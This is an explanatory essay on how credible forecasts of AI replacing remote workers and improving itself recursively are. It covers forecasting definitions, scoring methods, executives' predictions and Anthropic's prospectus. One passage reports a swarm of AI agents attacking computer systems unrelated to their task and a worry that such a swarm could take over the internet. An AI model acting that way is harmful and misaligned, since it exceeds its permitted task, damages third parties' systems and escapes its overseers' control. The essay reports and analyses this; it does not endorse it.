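# Forecasts that AI will soon replace remote workers and improve itself, and how credible they are

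## What is being forecast and how a forecast is judged

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and many of their leaders and staff expect those systems to match skilled people at most computer work within a few years. Forecasters outside the companies have also estimated when this will happen and how likely it is, with some dates as early as 2027. Two claims are common in these forecasts. The remote-worker claim is that AI will be able to do any job that a person can do entirely at a computer. The self-improvement claim is that AI will take over the research that makes AI better, so that each advance speeds up the next. People often make both claims together, but different evidence would support each, and one could turn out to be true without the other.

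### The drop-in remote worker

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays published that June after he had worked at OpenAI, describes a "drop-in remote worker". This is an AI agent, meaning a program that takes actions on a computer as well as answering questions. An employer could take it on like a new remote employee and have it do the whole job, without reorganizing the work around it. Aschenbrenner pictured it going through onboarding, messaging colleagues, using the company's software, and working alone for the equivalent of weeks to finish a large project.

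Aschenbrenner's argument relied on that last condition. He expected the models of the next few years to need a lot of tedious work on workflows and infrastructure before they covered their cost. He thought the drop-in worker would need far less, so the economic value of AI might jump when such a worker arrived instead of rising steadily.

He compared GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model when he wrote, to a smart new employee five minutes into the job, who hasn't yet read the company's documents or met the team. It could think coherently for only hundreds of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. He roughly estimated that people think at 100 tokens a minute, so this was equivalent to a few minutes of human work. A project lasting months would take millions of tokens. GPT-4 also couldn't use a computer as a person does, to join video calls and read shared documents.

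A chatbot falls well short of replacing a remote worker, because the person asking the questions is still responsible for the job. A coding agent gets closer: it takes a programming task, edits the files, runs the tests and returns a finished change. Aschenbrenner offered Devin, an early coding agent, as a first glimpse of what was coming. But even an excellent coding agent may cover only the part of an engineer's job that arrives as a written task. Someone else still has to find out what the customer meant or remember why the last attempt failed.

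Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a looser term. It roughly means AI that matches people across most cognitive work, but definitions vary. *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress* (Goldman, 2024) quotes OpenAI's definition, an autonomous system that "outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". Read literally, this includes physical work such as nursing and bricklaying, which remote workers don't do, and it doesn't specify how hard the system would be for an employer to put to use. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, collects several other definitions. Some researchers compare AI with a typical worker across most professions. Hendrycks and colleagues compare it with a well-educated adult across ten domains of cognition, and on their scale GPT-4 scored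 27% and the later GPT-5 scored 57%.

Aschenbrenner gave two meanings of AGI on a single page. The first was AI that could automate basically every job people can do remotely, which is the remote-worker claim. The second was AI that could fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer, which is most of the self-improvement claim. Nobody can check a forecast of "AGI by 2027" until its author picks one. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, has mostly dropped the term for this reason, and its *AI Futures Model* (2025) uses narrower milestones. Anthropic's dated prediction is for "powerful AI", which it defines as AI that can carry out long tasks by itself and is at or above the level of a Nobel laureate in most fields, though few remote jobs require anything like that ability.

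An AI could reliably finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day and still not be a drop-in remote worker by Aschenbrenner's description, if it knew no more about the firm's habits in its sixth month than in its first. His point about the recruit was that people become useful after a month because they have picked things up.

An AI might not need a new kind of learning to replace a remote worker. Aschenbrenner thought a model might be onboarded simply by holding a very large amount of company material in context at once. An AI that kept its own notes and reread them every morning might also seem to its employer much like one that had learned. Whether such a system counts as a replacement depends on who keeps it informed. If a colleague has to write a new briefing for every task, the employer has rebuilt the job around the AI and has bought a coding agent rather than a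 replacement. If the system keeps itself informed and its work is better for it by month six, it counts, however it works internally. An AI that doesn't retain what it learns may already be able to replace a contractor whose job consists of unrelated one-day tasks, so a claim that AI can replace remote workers has to specify which jobs it covers.

Several observers also see memory as the remaining gap. Sarma and colleagues report that Hendrycks and colleagues found critical deficits in long-term memory. The 2025 essay *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* lists memory, continuous learning, judgement and insight among the functions that may be missing. Its author admits to not really knowing, since ChatGPT already has a form of memory and something still seems to be missing.

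### Recursive self-improvement

The statistician I. J. Good (1965) set out the argument behind the self-improvement claim in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could do the same in turn. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind, and that people would not need to invent anything after the first ultraintelligent machine.

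"Unquestionably" is too strong. Good's premises establish that such a machine could design a better one, but not how much better or how soon. If each improvement is harder to find than the one before, and the new machine's extra ability does not make up the difference, the machines keep improving ever more slowly and there is no intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* later recast the problem as one of growth rates under "cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much additional intelligence a system gains by using its intelligence to improve itself. This is an empirical question that cannot be settled by definition.

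Recursive self-improvement now means a loop in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research even better. This requires less than Good's version, in which a machine had to outperform everyone at everything. Aschenbrenner argued that automating AI research alone would be enough. He described the researcher's job as reading the literature, forming ideas, testing them in experiments and interpreting the results, all done at a computer without robots or laboratory benches. He accepted that limited computing power for experiments would slow the work somewhat.

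"AI improving itself" can refer to three very different stages. In the first, people decide what to study and do much of the work, and AI speeds up parts of it. In the second, AI does most of the research, including writing the code, running the experiments and proposing many of them, but the work would falter if people stopped choosing directions and checking results. In the third, AI chooses, carries out and judges the research that produces its successor without human involvement, and the successor then continues the process.

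A true statement about one stage is easily mistaken for a statement about another. In February 2026 OpenAI described its model GPT-5.3-Codex as "instrumental in creating itself", which Sarma and colleagues quote. That description is compatible with AI helping researchers and is not evidence of a closed loop. Sarma and colleagues put the threshold at automation of all or nearly all of AI research and development. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, a commentary on the forecasts of that November, grants that self-improvement has no single starting moment but finds it useful to speak of a point where it has clearly begun, with people increasingly out of the loop and progress speeding up in a way that should continue.

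### Milestones on the way up

The AI Futures Project forecasts when AI will reach named points on this ladder. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines the automated coder as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A company could pass that point and still find its engineers well worth their salaries. The group's mathematical model uses a stricter test. Without any human coders, an AI project must move as fast as it would with human coders and no AI, while using at most 5% of its computing power on the AI coders. This milestone falls between AI helping researchers and AI doing most of the research, because writing code is only part of the work.

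The milestone is also hard to observe, because no company is likely to face that choice in public. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* asked how anyone would know it had arrived, and whether AI might speed up development tenfold before a company could do without its engineers. That could happen, because a tool can multiply what people produce long before it can replace them.

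The superhuman AI researcher is a higher milestone. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes it as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Besides coding, it requires "research taste", the group's name for skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. AI could then improve itself without human researchers, although a company might prefer to keep people in charge. The group also wrote in 2025 that such an AI would make all human researchers obsolete. That does not quite follow from the comparison, because AI and people together could still outdo AI alone.

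Top-expert-dominating AI is better than the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The AI Futures Project's model usually places it after the superhuman AI researcher, as a product of automated research. Under the group's 2025 test, an AI qualifies if it could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. It must be able to do any tenth of those jobs at once using half of the country's AI computing power. This test is close to the strongest form of the remote-worker claim, but an AI could pass it without being "drop-in", because three months of preparation by a large technology company is much more than an ordinary employer does for a new hire.

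### Why either claim could come true first

AI could start improving itself before it can replace remote workers, because AI companies know the researcher's job well and gain directly from automating it. They may also be able to work around their models' weaknesses. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project wrote in December 2025 that poor continual learning and the need for large amounts of data seemed to him plausible limits of current methods, but he was not sure that AI research had to wait for a solution to either. A company could update its models regularly, train them on new practice tasks and let them manage huge files of notes. If research does not have to wait, an AI that would make a poor long-term employee at an insurer could still start the self-improvement loop.

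The AI remote worker could also come first, at least for most jobs. Keeping a firm's accounts does not take the judgement of the world's best scientists. An AI might learn how the firm works and do its accounts dependably while AI research was still held back by a lack of things the AI could not supply, such as computing power for experiments or new ideas. In some of the AI Futures Project's simulations, the intelligence explosion stalls until more computing power arrives, even after AI has taken over the research completely.

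AI research is a remote job, so an AI that could do every remote job could also do AI research, though that wouldn't necessarily speed up progress. Conversely, Mowshowitz expects a superhuman AI researcher to lead quickly to AI that can do all digital work, because its owner would use it to build that. If his reasoning is right, success on self-improvement is strong evidence that AI will soon be able to replace remote workers. An AI that can do one remote job, such as payroll, is much weaker evidence that self-improvement is near.

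### What makes a forecast checkable

A forecast that others can check states an event, a date, a probability and any conditions. For example, in November 2026 Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI would arrive before 2028, assuming "no substantial deliberate slowdown". Aschenbrenner's statement that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible" has an event and a date but no probability, so a reader could take it to mean 20% or 70%.

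A forecast may assume that governments and companies will not substantially halt AI development. If they do, the forecast is void, neither right nor wrong. That is fair, but a forecaster could also use the condition to excuse a failed forecast. "Substantial" therefore needs to be defined before the forecast's date arrives, since some company will always have delayed something.

A forecaster must also specify whether the event is a capability or its adoption. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when it is used in widespread products and when it measurably affects the economy or society. The gaps between these stages vary. American factories took up electricity two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector, but ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. Because of these gaps, a computer scientist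 who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

Capability and adoption are harder to separate for the drop-in remote worker, because ease of adoption is part of the definition. An ordinary technology can be capable and still spread slowly. But if employers are slow to adopt an AI system that they can supposedly hire like a person, that is evidence that it doesn't fit the definition, unless law or custom is holding them back.

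The wording of a question can by itself change the answers a great deal. In a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, AI researchers gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Much of this 69-year difference seems to come from the wording, since machines that beat people at every task could presumably do every occupation. Sarma and colleagues attribute part of the gap to full automation requiring economic deployment as well as capability. That looks doubtful, because the AI Futures Project gives the wording as all human occupations becoming "fully automatable", which is about what machines could do.

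A single date can also mislead if readers confuse the median with the most likely year. The median is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. The most likely year, or mode, is the year with the highest probability. Suppose someone gives 8% to 2027, 12% to 2028, 10% to 2029, 7% to 2030 and then 3% to every year from 2031 to 2051. The most likely year is 2028, but the median is 2035, when the running total first passes 50%. Aschenbrenner thought that the most likely year for AGI fell within the decade, because spending on computing power was growing too fast to continue at that rate beyond it, but that people could reasonably disagree about the median.

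Real forecasts have this lopsided shape. In December 2025, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project put a 10% chance on the full automation of coding by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. Headlines of "2027" and "2032" could both have come from his forecast. Forecasters also revise their medians. Between that December and the following spring, Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project. Changing a forecast on new evidence is not a fault, but anyone who scores a forecaster has to say which version they are scoring.

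### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score. For each forecast, write the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, subtract it from the stated probability, and square the difference. The score is the average of these squares:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (probability − outcome)²

A Brier score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Suppose a forecaster gives 90% to three events and only one of them happens. The event that happened adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 to the total, and each of the other two adds (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. The average is 1.63 / 3, or about 0.54. Someone who knew nothing and said 50% each time would have scored 0.25, which is much better.

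Forecasters also can't expect to improve their score by announcing a probability they don't believe. If you believe an event has probability q and announce p, your expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest, and therefore best, when p equals q.

The score reflects two skills. One is calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. About nine in ten of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster puts at 90% will happen. The other is distinguishing events that will happen from those that won't. In the example, saying 33% for all three events would have matched the overall frequency and scored 0.22, only slightly better than the 0.25 from saying 50% for each. Saying 90% for the event that happened and 10% for the other two would have scored 0.01.

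Three forecasts are a small sample, but even a short record can be evidence of overconfidence. If the events were independent, a perfectly calibrated forecaster who gave each a 90% chance would see at most one of the three happen less than 3% of the time. AI forecasts are rarely independent, however, because one surprise in the pace of progress can make them all wrong at once. A more basic problem, raised by Sarma and colleagues, is that no one has a record of resolved forecasts about AGI itself, and good calibration on short-term questions does not guarantee accuracy about an unprecedented event.

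Good himself wrote that an ultraintelligent machine was "more probable than not" within the twentieth century, in a passage reproduced on the website organism.earth. No such machine was built. If he meant 51%, his score is 0.26, hardly worse than a coin toss. If he meant 95%, it is 0.90. We can't tell from his wording which he meant. The failed forecast doesn't refute his argument about what such a machine would do.

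### Weighing evidence before the date arrives

Most of the dates in the current forecasts have not yet passed, so it is too early to calculate Brier scores for those forecasts. In the meantime, readers can use the likelihood ratio to judge how far a piece of evidence should change their belief in a claim. This ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

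Suppose you give 30% to the claim that AI will be able to do most remote jobs by some date, which is odds of 3 to 7. A trial then finds that an AI has done a real office job for six months, and you judge that result three times as likely if the claim is true than if it is false. Multiplying the odds by three gives 9 to 7, a probability of 9/16, or about 56%. If you had judged the result equally likely either way, you would have stayed at 30%, however impressive the trial looked.

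A second result of the same strength would take you to 27 to 7, about 79%, but only if it was independent of the first. With AI forecasts, it is easy to treat results as independent when they rest on the same evidence. In November 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published an estimate of how fast AI was advancing inside Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues named that report as the largest single reason for moving their dates earlier, and Mowshowitz described many other people revising their forecasts in response to it. Someone who has already taken the METR report into account learns little from seeing that several forecasters read it and moved the same way.

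## What AI companies predict, and how far their word counts as evidence

The heads of the leading AI companies have made many predictions about what AI will soon do, and several of their deadlines have not yet passed. They know more than outsiders about the systems under development, but they also profit when others believe them.

### The predictions that are still open

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who heads its research institute, has made the most precise forecast. In 2026 he put the chance of an AI model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at 60% or more, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. He meant that a person could tell the system to make a better version of itself and it would do so "completely autonomously". This would be fully automated recursive self-improvement, but the successor might be only slightly better, so Clark could be right without an intelligence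 explosion.

Clark gave a number, so others can score him, but a single forecast of 60% can't prove much. His Brier score, where lower is better, will be 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't. If a rival says 30%, the result will favour Clark's number by two to one if the event happens, and the rival's by seven to four if it doesn't.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives earlier but less precise dates. *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Amodei believes AI will be better than people "in almost everything" by 2027, which could mean the start or the end of that year. In January 2026 he wrote that AI may be only one or two years from building its next generation by itself, which would mean by January 2028. In a podcast interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he said he expected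 "a country of geniuses in a data center", his phrase for powerful AI, within a few years. Anthropic officially expects powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027, which is soon.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published in September 2026, Amodei (2026) described how a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He worried that in 6 to 12 months, between March and September 2027, such a swarm could be capable of taking over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers. He also wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI.

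In 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the German newspaper *Die Welt* that he would be "very surprised" if by 2030 there were no extremely capable models that "do things that we ourselves cannot do". In Quiroz-Gutierrez's headline, this became a prediction that AI would surpass human intelligence by 2030. Altman's own claim is weaker, because chess programs already do things we cannot do. He also said he could "easily imagine" AI doing 30% to 40% of the tasks in today's economy in the not very distant future, but he gave no deadline, so that statement can never be proved false.

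In December 2026 Altman talked mostly about OpenAI's next models. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026) reports him saying that they will be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe. APPSO's *奥特曼：我们正处在奇点前夜，下一代AI将发明过去无法发明的东西* (2026), a Chinese account of a podcast, reports that he expects people to use them, with huge amounts of computing power, to invent things nobody could invent before. He gave a new video game and a space elevator as examples, and said the order in which such things would arrive was very hard to predict. EconoTimes' *Sam Altman Says AI Could Compress Scientific Progress* (2026) reports his view that one year of AI-assisted science could match 100 to 1,000 years of progress, with computing power and institutions as the limits. For example, a drug that AI discovered within weeks would still have to go through trials.

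At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said there was about a 50% chance that AI would have all human cognitive abilities by the end of the decade. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also builds AI models, told the same forum that AI would be smarter than any person by the end of 2027 at the latest, and probably smarter than all of humanity together by about 2030 or 2031.

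| Speaker and date | Event | Deadline | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark, 2026 | AI trains its successor without human help | End of 2028 | 60% or more |
| Amodei, as reported in 2025 and 2026 | AI beats people "in almost everything" | 2027 | "Will" |
| Amodei, January 2026 | AI builds its next generation by itself | January 2028 | "May" |
| Amodei, September 2026 | A swarm of agents is able to take over the internet | September 2027 | "Could" |
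| Altman, 2025 | Models do things that people cannot | 2030 | "Very surprised" if not |
| Altman, December 2026 | A year of science matches 100 to 1,000 years | None | "Could" |
| Hassabis, January 2026 | AI has every human cognitive ability | End of the decade | About 50% |
| Musk, January 2026 | AI is smarter than any person | End of 2027 | "Will" |
| Musk, January 2026 | AI is smarter than all people together | 2030 or 2031 | "Probably" |

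No speaker in the table specifically predicts a drop-in remote worker or commits to a date for one, though Amodei's "almost everything" and Hassabis's full set of human abilities would both seem to include one. The companies' leaders are more specific about self-improvement.

### Different events under similar names

Some of the apparent disagreement comes from comparing different events. Hassabis gives a 50% chance by the end of the decade to AI that has every human cognitive ability. Clark gives a 60% chance by the end of 2028 to AI that trains its own successor, which it could do without having all those abilities. Someone could easily believe both forecasts. If the decade ends with 2030, they only need to think that Clark's event, if it happened by the end of 2028, would have at most an 83% chance (50 divided by 60) of leading to Hassabis's by the end of 2030.

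Musk's and Hassabis's dates may be compatible if "smarter than any person" means better at mathematics and most written examinations, but they are harder to reconcile if it means better at everything.

The word "singularity" is too vague to date AI progress. It usually means a point after which technology changes too fast for people to foresee or keep up with. In July 2026 Altman said that it had arrived, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). But in December, APPSO reports, he said that "we are on the eve of the singularity", although AI had not regressed in between.

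Anthropic's statements about self-improvement can also look contradictory. In June 2026 Marina Favaro and Clark wrote that AI had not yet reached recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and trains its successors without people driving each step (Fortune, 2026). In September Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement was "starting to happen" across the industry. In November his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed speed limits to prevent "full recursive self-improvement". The three statements are compatible if the September one is about AI speeding up research that people still direct, and the other two are about AI doing the research alone. Clark's 60% forecast is also about AI doing the research alone.

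### Reasons to discount what the companies say

In a March 2025 interview, Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, gave a common reason to distrust the companies: they have "made these big investments, and they have to pay off" (Barfield 2025, *Startups and academics clash*). He thought their warnings served the same purpose as their promises, because a company that calls its technology too dangerous for anyone else to operate makes the public depend on that company.

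AI companies have a financial motive for making these forecasts. In November 2026 Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public for the first time. *Anthropic最新招股书改了10个地方，更像恐怖小说了* (梁, 2026), which compares two versions of its prospectus, puts the net proceeds at about $84.6 billion at the middle of the proposed price range, including a private sale of shares. Each extra dollar on the share price would bring in nearly $0.8 billion more. OpenAI has also filed confidentially for a share offering, according to PitchBook (2026), though *‘We now have an AI research intern’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman said in September he had no timeline for one.

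A motive to predict something makes the prediction weaker evidence, but doesn't make it false. Suppose a chief executive has a 90% chance of announcing that AI will soon replace remote workers if that is true, and a 70% chance if it is false, because investors like to hear it either way. The likelihood ratio is 9/7, so someone who gave the claim a 30% chance before the announcement should raise that to about 36%. Hearing the same executive repeat it at the next conference should barely change their estimate.

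Kersting's argument also has a weakness, because if hopeful and frightening forecasts are both marketing, nothing a company says could count against his view. A fair test has to use statements that would hurt the company if it didn't mean them.

In his November essay, Amodei says that many people joined Anthropic because they admired some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He presents this as a way to spread good practice through the industry. It also means that Anthropic's reputation for taking powerful AI seriously helps it recruit, and this would be true whether powerful AI was two years away or twenty.

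Sean O hEigeartaigh, who directs a programme on the future of AI at the University of Cambridge, offered Barfield a less cynical explanation. People who are very optimistic about present techniques are more likely to take jobs at the companies betting on them. Such staff are sincere, but they held their view before they saw anything confidential, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent observers.

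Self-selection does less to explain why people change their minds after joining an AI company. Amodei wrote in September that slowing AI down had "made little sense" in 2023, but that over the previous few months he had become convinced it was needed. APPSO reports that Altman, who long called himself an accelerationist, now seriously discusses setting some limit on the growth of AI's capabilities. Both men moved towards a position that is awkward for someone who sells AI, so their shift is better evidence than their earlier optimism.

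Self-selection also affects where sceptics work. According to Barfield, more than three-quarters of respondents to a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence thought that "scaling up current approaches" was unlikely to produce AGI. People with that opinion have less reason to leave a university for an AI company. The question was also about a method, not a date, so a respondent could agree with the majority and still expect AGI by 2030 from a new approach.

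### What insiders can see

Leaders of AI companies have used models that the public has not, so they can know about capabilities that outsiders would miss if they judged AI only by the products on sale. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, Altman said in 2025 that OpenAI had built models more advanced than GPT-5 but lacked the infrastructure to release them. In late November and early December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in existing encryption. According to APPSO, eight technology companies, including those two, then brought forward their move to stronger encryption to the first half of 2027, and the US National Security Agency urged others to speed up.

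This advantage is greatest for the near future. Someone who has used a model due out next spring knows a lot about what AI will do then, less about 2028 and very little about 2030. The advantage also matters more for forecasts about self-improvement than for those about remote work, because the staff of an AI company can watch AI doing their own jobs. They can't watch it in the same way in an insurer's claims department. Whether an AI could take over a job there depends partly on the insurer's records, customers and habits, which the insurer's managers know better than AI company staff do.

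Leaders' private statements may be better evidence of what they believe than their public ones. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Altman told OpenAI's employees about three proposals the industry had discussed for developing AI safely. Employees can compare such a talk with what they see at work, so exaggerating to them is riskier than exaggerating on a podcast. But the press reported the talk within about a week, and the head of a company that size has to expect that.

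### What Anthropic told its investors

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first file a registration statement, known as an S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated October 26, warns investors, among many other things, that the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

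Over the next two weeks, Anthropic changed what it said about AI speeding up its research. Its safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". In an amendment filed on November 2, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). In another amendment, filed on November 10, it said that it had already met the threshold. It reached this judgement from its expectations for later models and the general pace of its progress, not from the performance of its current models (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*).

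The threshold is a doubling of the speed of progress, so that one year brings as much progress as two otherwise would. Making researchers twice as productive doesn't count as a doubling of progress. Automated research, rather than extra staff or computing power, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the gain, and the trend must look likely to lead to even greater acceleration. A company could meet this threshold while its human researchers were still essential. A model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost would also meet it, but Anthropic wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem close to that.

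An S-1 carries more legal risk than an interview. Under American securities law, people who buy the shares can sue the company if the document misstates or omits an important fact, even if the mistake was honest. But the threshold statement is an opinion about the future, and the US Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that a sincere opinion is not a false statement just because it turns out to be wrong. The company can still be liable if it didn't hold the opinion, or if it misled investors by omitting facts about the opinion's basis. The threat of a lawsuit is therefore a reason to think that Anthropic believes what it wrote, but only a weak reason to think that it is right.

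Lawyers also push companies to warn too much, because investors sue over risks that a prospectus left out and seldom over risks that it exaggerated. But a standard warning doesn't usually change from week to week. Within eight days, Anthropic changed its warning from "may imminently meet" to "have met" and removed a line saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. This looks like a deliberate decision. It also has consequences, because the policy sets out plans for a company at this threshold, such as recording critical AI development work and using AI to look for concerning behaviour by insiders, both people and AI systems.

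Anthropic is also pitching faster research to investors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the October filing to mean that the core business plan is "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and that Anthropic would lose to its rivals without it. On that reading, the threshold statement is a warning to regulators but also good news for shareholders, so it shouldn't get the extra weight of an admission against Anthropic's own interests.

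Outsiders also can't check the reasoning. Zinner points out that the filing doesn't name the future models behind the statement or give a size or date for the expected acceleration. METR, the evaluator that examined Anthropic's internal data, could not publish the company's forecasts for future models because Anthropic had redacted them. Anthropic says it made the redactions because the material could help other AI developers move faster.

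### The calls for a slowdown

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Amodei called on companies to slow how fast they improve their models. Other company heads, including Altman and Musk, backed him within days, according to *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026). Axios later reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that Hassabis had also supported the call.

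In November Amodei outlined a law for the companies with the most capable models. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside the companies. It would also make a company wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

Amodei's call for limits on his own company's product is weaker evidence of sincerity than it may seem, because most of the sacrifice depends on others acting too. Of the three steps in his September plan, he committed Anthropic to only one without waiting for others, which was to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. The second step needs cooperation from the rest of the industry, and the third needs it from other countries. Mowshowitz concludes from the S-1 that Anthropic will not slow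 down alone. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission, but this is also his own testimony.

A company that didn't expect AI to improve itself could also support a speed limit on self-improvement, because it would expect the limit never to affect it. The evaluators are better evidence of what a company believes, because they inconvenience it now, whether or not AI later improves itself.

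Anthropic might also gain from a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that the company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive proposed to slow it. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios, meaning that established firms shape the rules to suit themselves, usually by making it harder for newcomers to compete. A company of Anthropic's size could afford mandatory audits and resident evaluators more easily than a start-up could.

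Chatbot subscribers made a related complaint when they sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on September 18. They claimed that company leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors, the Associated Press reported that month. If rival companies all agree to improve their products more slowly, their customers lose the benefit of competition.

If Sacks and the subscribers are right about who benefits, the companies give up little by making the calls, so the calls are weak evidence of sincerity. Neither complaint is a reason to think AI is not speeding up its own development, since a company can want rules that favour it and still be right about the danger. Days before the lawsuit, Amodei had written that some forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. He evidently saw a legal risk and went ahead, which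 is slight evidence that he is sincere.

### Whether the money matches the dates

Contracts should be better evidence of what companies believe than essays are. By the November 2 filing, Anthropic had signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, almost all for computing power and infrastructure. Commitments of that size might suggest, but don't prove, that the company expects something extraordinary.

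The payments are spread over several years. About $69.8 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026, and Anthropic expects to incur nearly half of the total by the end of 2030, according to AdValorem's *Anthropic's Amended S-1* (2026). About $213.8 billion is for arrangements with termination rights or unmet conditions. Mowshowitz puts the company's cash at $131 billion, which would cover the first year's payments nearly twice.

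Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, as Rijo reports. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, stresses the slowdown within that year. Rijo's figures imply that revenue grew about 144% over the previous quarter in the second quarter and 47% in the third. At the end of October, revenue was running at $81 billion a year, according to 第一财经's *壹评级：Anthropic更新招股书，上市表现将影响全球AI算力链风偏* (2026).

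Half of $895.4 billion, spread over the four and a quarter years to the end of 2030, is about $105 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue would have to rise by less than a third from October's level to match that, and by more to cover wages and other expenses. A company could sign the same contracts if it expected AI to become a very good and very popular coding tool, even if it didn't expect a country of geniuses in 2027.

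Investors' expectations also fit the slower story. PitchBook calculated that Anthropic's earlier valuation of $965 billion required revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030. Reaching that from October's level would take growth of about 50% a year, whereas revenue had just grown twelvefold in a year. The required revenue is also only 1% to 1.5% of the $30 trillion potential market that Anthropic has advertised, according to Karpf. If AI could do any computer job long before 2030, one might expect its leading seller to earn more than that. But competition could push prices so low that customers kept most of the benefit, so a modest revenue forecast doesn't rule out the claim that AI will soon replace remote workers.

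Anthropic has bought less computing power than one might expect from a company that truly believes powerful AI is a year or two away, and the podcast interview with Amodei covered whether it was underinvesting. This restraint suggests that Anthropic is not certain enough of its date to stake the company on it, but it is compatible with a sincere forecast. Data centres take years of payments, and a company that bought enough for a 2027 boom could go bankrupt if the boom came in 2029. A leader who sincerely put the chance of powerful AI by 2027 at 60% would still have to plan for the other 40%.

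OpenAI's building programme is just as hard to interpret. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that when Altman visited the company's data centre site in Abilene, Texas, in 2025, he said everything OpenAI was building would still not be enough to meet demand for ChatGPT. With that much demand, the company needs the buildings whether or not AI soon learns to improve itself.

### What testimony alone can establish

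The companies' statements are the best evidence when they describe something that is already happening. Amodei's statement that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research is about his own workplace, his company has repeated part of it in a document it can be sued over, and an outside evaluator has seen some of the data. The statement is credible about the direction of the effect, but not its size. The company's risk report in August was more restrained than his essay a month later. Zinner reports that Anthropic wrote in the August report that leading indicators pointed to acceleration "by less than a factor of 2", and that it was fairly confident the 2025 speedup had come from causes other than AI.

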